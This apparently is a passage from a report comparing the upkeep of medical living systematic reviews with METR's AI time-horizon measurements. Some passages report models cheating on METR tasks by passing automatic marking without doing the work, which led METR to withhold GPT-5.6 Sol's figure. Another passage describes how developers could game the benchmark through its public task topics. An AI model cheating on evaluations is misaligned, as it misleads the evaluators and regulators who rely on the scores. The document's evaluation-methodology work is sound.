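- Print the date of the data beside each figure, as well as the date of the report.
- Check every fast-moving number again in the week before publication, and add a footnote if it is too late to change the text.
- Write "between 2019 and 2024" and "since 2024" for two rates, and use a range only for uncertainty.
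- Give somebody the job of rechecking the main figures every few months until the next edition.

Recording the date a source was accessed also helps. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a paper from November, cites both the Safety Report and the UN panel's report with the access date 21 October 2026. If either body changes its text, readers can tell which version the paper used, provided that someone saved a copy from around that day. The authors could have ensured this by saving one themselves.

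Before fixing a figure in a rule, a regulator can also ask the figure's producer for the current version, the expected size of the next revision and the date it is due. If the producer can't give the expected size or date of that revision, the figure probably shouldn't be written into law.

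## The cost of upkeep and the decision to stop

A producer can promise a date for its next revision only if it expects to have the people and money to do the work. Medicine has the best evidence on how often such promises are kept, because hundreds of teams have tried to maintain living reviews and other researchers have counted how many succeeded.

### What a living review costs

*Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* followed six pilot reviews, three of them at Cochrane, in 2017 and 2018. Researchers interviewed 27 people who worked on the reviews, including authors, editors and search specialists, and surveyed the teams monthly about their hours. Two to four authors maintained each review, and five of the six teams had some money for staff.

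Teams screened between 3 and 300 new papers a month, and authors spent between 5 minutes and 32 hours a month on a review. Cochrane's information specialists spent between half an hour and 6 hours. Five of the six teams found new studies, but only one republished its review during the pilot.

One information specialist said that the search for an ordinary update takes one to five days and is then not due again for two years. A living review needs about a morning's work every month, or roughly 12 working days over the same two years. Authors hoped that working in small, regular batches would save them time, and some got faster with practice. Even so, one author called the work "a job that never ends", and almost all the participants thought that living reviews depended on continued funding and support.

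The evaluation concluded that living reviews are feasible. That is fair for a pilot of less than a year in which a coordinator kept the Cochrane teams' work moving. But the interviewers had worked on the pilot programme themselves, and the study ended before the teams' enthusiasm had much time to fade.

### How many reviews survived

*How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* reports a search of a World Health Organization database for titles containing "living systematic review". It found 97 such reviews on COVID-19 by November 2022, and teams had updated only 34 of them (35%). Teams had updated seven of the nine reviews from the first half of 2020, but only seven of the 22 from the first half of 2021, although these had been out for more than a year. No team had clearly stated that its review had ended.

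De Silva and colleagues found that Cochrane had updated 12 of its 25 COVID-19 living reviews by June 2023, and only four more than once. They cite two other counts, in which about a quarter of 64 COVID-19 reviews and 38% of 213 reviews on all subjects had been updated.

Living reviews are updated much less often than their label implies, but still more often than ordinary reviews. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* reports that 63% of Cochrane's 8,141 ordinary reviews of treatments and other interventions were never updated, and that updates to the rest typically took almost five years.

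Living systematic reviews also tend to stop abruptly. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) examined 76 of them, with a median of two versions each. Teams that published updates mostly kept close to their schedules, with a median gap 12% longer than planned. But eight of the 19 reviews that had a schedule and at least one update had since gone more than three times the planned interval without a further update. None of the 76 carried a retirement notice.

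De Silva and colleagues interviewed review authors, who gave several reasons for stopping. The pandemic became less urgent, clinicians went back to their patients, funders withdrew their money, and poor studies accumulated faster than good ones. Publication also slowed. Within three months, Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 and none of the 13 submitted later. Several authors thought their conclusions still held but had no easy way to tell readers. De Silva and colleagues call reviews that are living in name only "zombie" reviews, and counted 119 relevant trials that the Cochrane reviews had not yet included.

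The practical guide's team had similar trouble with its own review of people infected without symptoms. Its search returned 89 records in March 2020 and 4,213 in February 2021. The seven core members couldn't keep up, so they recruited 20 volunteers who each gave at least three hours a month. Even so, 16 months passed between the fourth version and the fifth. A large institution can sustain a much faster pace. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pan American Health Organization updated its review of COVID-19 treatments 48 times, and that the review grew from 44 studies to 924 trials.

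### What a time horizon costs

Review teams read studies that other people have paid for, but METR has to produce its own evidence. According to its time-horizon page, staff first arrange access to the new model, connect it to software that lets it use tools, and try it on a small set of practice tasks to remove failures unrelated to its ability. They then run it six times on every task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all.

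The runs would take a day if nothing went wrong, but the software breaks or a task needs fixing, and staff have to restart some of them. Programs and people then look for runs in which the model cheated by passing the automatic marking without doing the task, and several reviewers examine the suspicious ones. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

METR logged just over 20 models between March 2025 and May 2026. If staff had tested them one after another, at one to two weeks each, the work would have filled between a third and 70% of those 14 months.

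Building tasks takes more work, and the amount grows as models improve. With METR's usual four people per task, timing 30 tasks of 15 minutes takes 30 hours of skilled work, while timing 30 tasks of 40 hours takes 4,800 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. If the tasks have to keep pace with the best models, the hours needed double each time the time horizon does. That probably explains why METR relied mostly on estimated times for its November tasks.

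Measuring time horizons at higher reliability also takes more work. METR estimated in a January note that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths. A model that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so a shorter run of passes would be weak evidence of 99% reliability. Faulty tasks would also have to be far rarer than 1%. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could pass more than 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

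### What missing models do to a trend

METR warns readers not to treat its series as a complete record of the most capable models. It tends to prioritize models whose risks it is assessing, and in August 2026 its page still listed three recent models without a value.

METR fits the doubling time only to models that set a record, so skipping a weak model doesn't affect the estimate, but skipping a strong one distorts it. Suppose the true records were 10 hours and then 14 hours, and METR missed the second. A later model with a 12-hour horizon would then wrongly count as a record and pull the trend down.

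If gaps fall at random, they mostly make the trend less precise. But the strongest models are the most likely to be missing, because they exceed what the tasks can measure, and their absence can make progress appear to slow when it hasn't. Suppose five models come out 131 days apart while horizons double every 131 days, and individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The tasks can't measure anything above the trend's value on the last date, so the fifth model gets a figure only if it falls below the trend. Models below the trend are on average 0.4 doublings below it. A line fitted to all five points then gives a doubling time of 142 days instead of 131.

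Publishing "more than 16 hours" for a model that exceeds the limit avoids much of this bias. Medical statisticians routinely handle such values, for example when a patient is still alive at the end of a trial, and the same methods would work for a trend in time horizons.

### The 16-hour ceiling

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Metavert puts the estimate at 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55, and reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

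We can't learn much from five tasks. A model with an even chance of passing each one would pass at least four, or at most one, 37.5% of the time. Running the model six times on each task helps less than it seems to, because models usually pass every attempt at a task or fail every one.

Above the task-length ceiling, the estimate depends mainly on the shape of the fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) found that capping task lengths at 8 hours lowered 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%. A model with a 12-hour horizon would therefore still score more than 10 hours, with the part above 8 hours extrapolated from the curve.

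A few weeks later, on 26 June, METR reported that it couldn't give a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating. The horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and about 71 hours if METR left those runs out. The gap is 2.65 doublings, or nearly a year of progress at 131 days per doubling. Adding longer tasks wouldn't have closed it, because the two figures differ in how they treat cheating.

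### Freeze, replace, widen or withdraw

A producer whose measure is failing has four main options, and METR has used all of them.

| Option | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the series and keep the old values | Time Horizon 1.0, which ends with models from November 2025 | People go on quoting it as current |
| Replace it with a new series | The longer tasks of November 2026 | Old and new values may not be comparable |
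| Widen the interval | Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours | Readers quote the middle figure anyway |
| Withdraw the figure | GPT-5.6 Sol | The most interesting model has no value |

Replacing the series is the best answer when the tasks have become too easy, provided the producer freezes the old series and gives it a clear end date. Widening the interval is only a stopgap, because METR has hardly any tasks above 16 hours to calculate it from.

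Withdrawing a single figure makes sense when it depends on a choice that readers could reasonably make differently. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two numbers with their conditions are more informative than either alone or an average. The COVID-19 team made a similar decision in the fifth and sixth versions of its review. Because the studies' results varied more with every update, it replaced the pooled estimate of how many infected people have no symptoms with the range of those results and the range a future study might find.

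A ceiling also matters less to some users than to others. An estimate of "more than 16 hours" is enough for a regulator that wants to know whether a model has passed 8 hours, but it is of little use to a forecaster extending the trend.

### Writing the stopping rule in advance

*How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* recommends that authors state in the protocol when they will stop. Some COVID-19 teams named the month they would stop. The guide's team planned to stop once its estimates were stable or the question no longer mattered. The *BMJ*, a medical journal, gives a living review two years, after which editors and authors assess whether it should continue.

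Some recent protocols set specific rules for when to continue updates. Vints's *Myokines as mediators of exercise-induced cognitive changes in older adults* commits to at least five years of updates, but the review may become an ordinary one if the evidence is no longer uncertain or the field stops moving quickly. *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis* requires a check every three months on whether new studies would make a substantial difference. If they wouldn't, the team works on other reviews in the same project. Such planning was rarer during the pandemic, when only six of Cochrane's 25 living reviews gave conditions for leaving living mode.

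A medical review can end because the answer has settled, but a time-horizon series will more often end because its tasks can no longer measure the best models. Its protocol therefore needs a rule for deciding when that has happened. The rule could use the ratio of the interval's upper bound to the estimate, which grows when too few tasks are hard enough to show where a model's success rate falls.

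| METR's estimate | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, original tasks | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks, December 2025 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, larger set of tasks, January 2026 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3.4 |

If METR had promised to stop giving single figures and start replacing tasks whenever this ratio passed 3, the rule would have applied from December until the January tasks. It would have applied again by early March, when Cotra gave the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, two months before METR posted its notice. This isn't a real test, because it is easy to choose a threshold of 3 after seeing the numbers. But it suggests that a simple rule could have given earlier warning from figures METR was already publishing.

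A protocol for an AI estimate should probably cover two other endings. If the money runs out, the producer should post a closing notice and say who, if anyone, is taking over. The producer should also decide beforehand what share of runs would have to involve cheating for it to withhold a figure.

### Who pays and who gains

Teams writing medical reviews lost funding while they were still supposed to be updating them. Some continued with money from their own institutions, which meant the updates competed with all their other research, and others retired their reviews. Small revisions also rarely earn much academic credit. One pilot team published frequent updates but saw "not much difference between versions" and described the effort as "a lot of work for a diminishing return".

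AI evaluators face the same pressure. A new set of week-long tasks attracts more attention than a dated note that three models are still waiting. The five-month gap in METR's log presumably arose partly because staff were busy building the tasks they released in November. That was probably the right priority, but a funder who pays only for new tasks should expect such gaps. Paying one person to maintain the existing series would be cheap compared with building new tasks.

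Relying on one producer adds to the risk. Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project have both used METR's time horizons, so if METR stopped publishing, both would lose an input that nobody else could quickly supply. Duplication also catches mistakes, although the practical guide treats overlapping reviews as waste and found four living reviews on rapid COVID-19 tests alone. Natarajan and colleagues describe three groups that searched separately for trials of long-COVID treatments, and only about a quarter of the trials turned up in all three searches. A second producer of long, human-timed tasks would be expensive but worth paying for. A cheaper safeguard would be for METR to deposit its private tasks with another evaluator, who could continue the series if METR stopped.

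Developers benefit from a high score and can influence it. *How to game the METR plot* noted that METR had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 were, and that the topics were public. A company that trained a model on three of those topics could raise its success rate in that range from 7 in 14 to 10 in 14, perhaps without intending to. A commenter objected that the trend also rests on six years of earlier data and on similar trends in other datasets. That is a good defense of the long-run trend, but not of a single new model's score, which is what a company would advertise.

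Keeping tasks private is the obvious remedy, but it adds to the upkeep. To test an open-weight model, METR has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no copy of the tasks. Outsiders also can't inspect private tasks.

### Frequent updates or fewer, better-checked ones

Cotra's January forecasts show why prompt updates matter. At the 2019 to 2025 pace, the longest horizon would have reached somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but the best model had already reached about 12 hours by early March. A forecaster who relied on annual releases would have spent the year using a figure that was out of date within weeks.

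Models that wait months for a value, or never get one, do far more than testing time to make the series out of date. At 131 days per doubling, horizons grow by about 8% during two weeks of testing, which is trivial compared with the intervals.

Each release needs checking, which is an argument for making fewer of them. METR's regularization mistake lasted through several additions to the series before METR corrected it in March. Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots that show how well human completion time predicts difficulty for AI, especially as evaluators add longer tasks. Producing these plots for every new model would slow down an already stretched team.

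The two aims conflict less if a producer publishes both quick updates and slower, fuller ones. During the pandemic, the journal *Annals of Internal Medicine* published short alerts when new studies left a review's conclusions unchanged and a major update when the conclusions changed. METR could similarly publish a provisional value for each model within weeks, and once or twice a year release a checked version of the whole series, with the doubling time and the plots. Ideally, the checker would be someone who hadn't run the tests. News stories would still quote provisional values, but readers would know which numbers were likely to change.

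### Whether AI tools make upkeep cheaper

Natarajan and colleagues collected results from 24 studies of 34 AI tools that help with medical reviews. On average, the tools found 96% of the items they should have found. Precision, the share of the items they picked that were correct, ranged from 0.2% to 100%, so some tools produced hundreds of false leads for every real one.

The language models in these tests did well at sorting papers. GPT-4o found every study that reviewers finally included, and in simulations it cut the screening work by 65 to 85%. But its sensitivity in matching the reviewers' first judgements from titles and summaries varied from 58% to 100% between updates. In tests on seven reviews, the program LitQuest left people to screen 36% of the records, and a check of a sample of the records it rejected found no mistakes.

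Copying data out of studies was harder. Researchers gave the same material to GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which agreed on 87% of the items and were right on 94% of those. When they disagreed, each model criticised the other's answer, which raised accuracy on those items to 76%. About 8% of all items would still be wrong, including about 5% on which both models agreed. A reviewer who checked only the disagreements would miss that 5%.

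These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable, so error rates have probably fallen. But replacing models quickly also adds upkeep. The 2025 protocol *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* includes a plan to test GPT-4o for selecting studies. Switching to a newer model halfway through a living review changes the method, so the reviewers would need to test the new model on papers they had already sorted and record the change.

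Automated searching alone doesn't keep a review current. The COVID-19 team's program collected 100 to 200 new records every week, but the team still took 16 months to publish its fifth version. Of the 34 tools, only one dealt with publishing updates.

AI tools could help AI forecasters more than they help reviewers, because much of the upkeep is programming. A tool could list new models, compare each week's data file with the last, rerun a forecast when an input changes, and draft the status notice. METR already uses language models to flag possible cheating, with people making the final decisions. Outside checks are also getting easier. ErnestScribbler reported that AI wrote nearly all the code for the November reanalysis of METR's trend, so one person can now test a result that once needed a team.

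People still have to do the most expensive work. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of November's AI-designed evaluations useful, and a task's human completion time has to come from people who attempt it or from an expert's guess. A producer that uses AI for the routine work could use the hours it saves to time people on the longest tasks, where METR's estimates are weakest.
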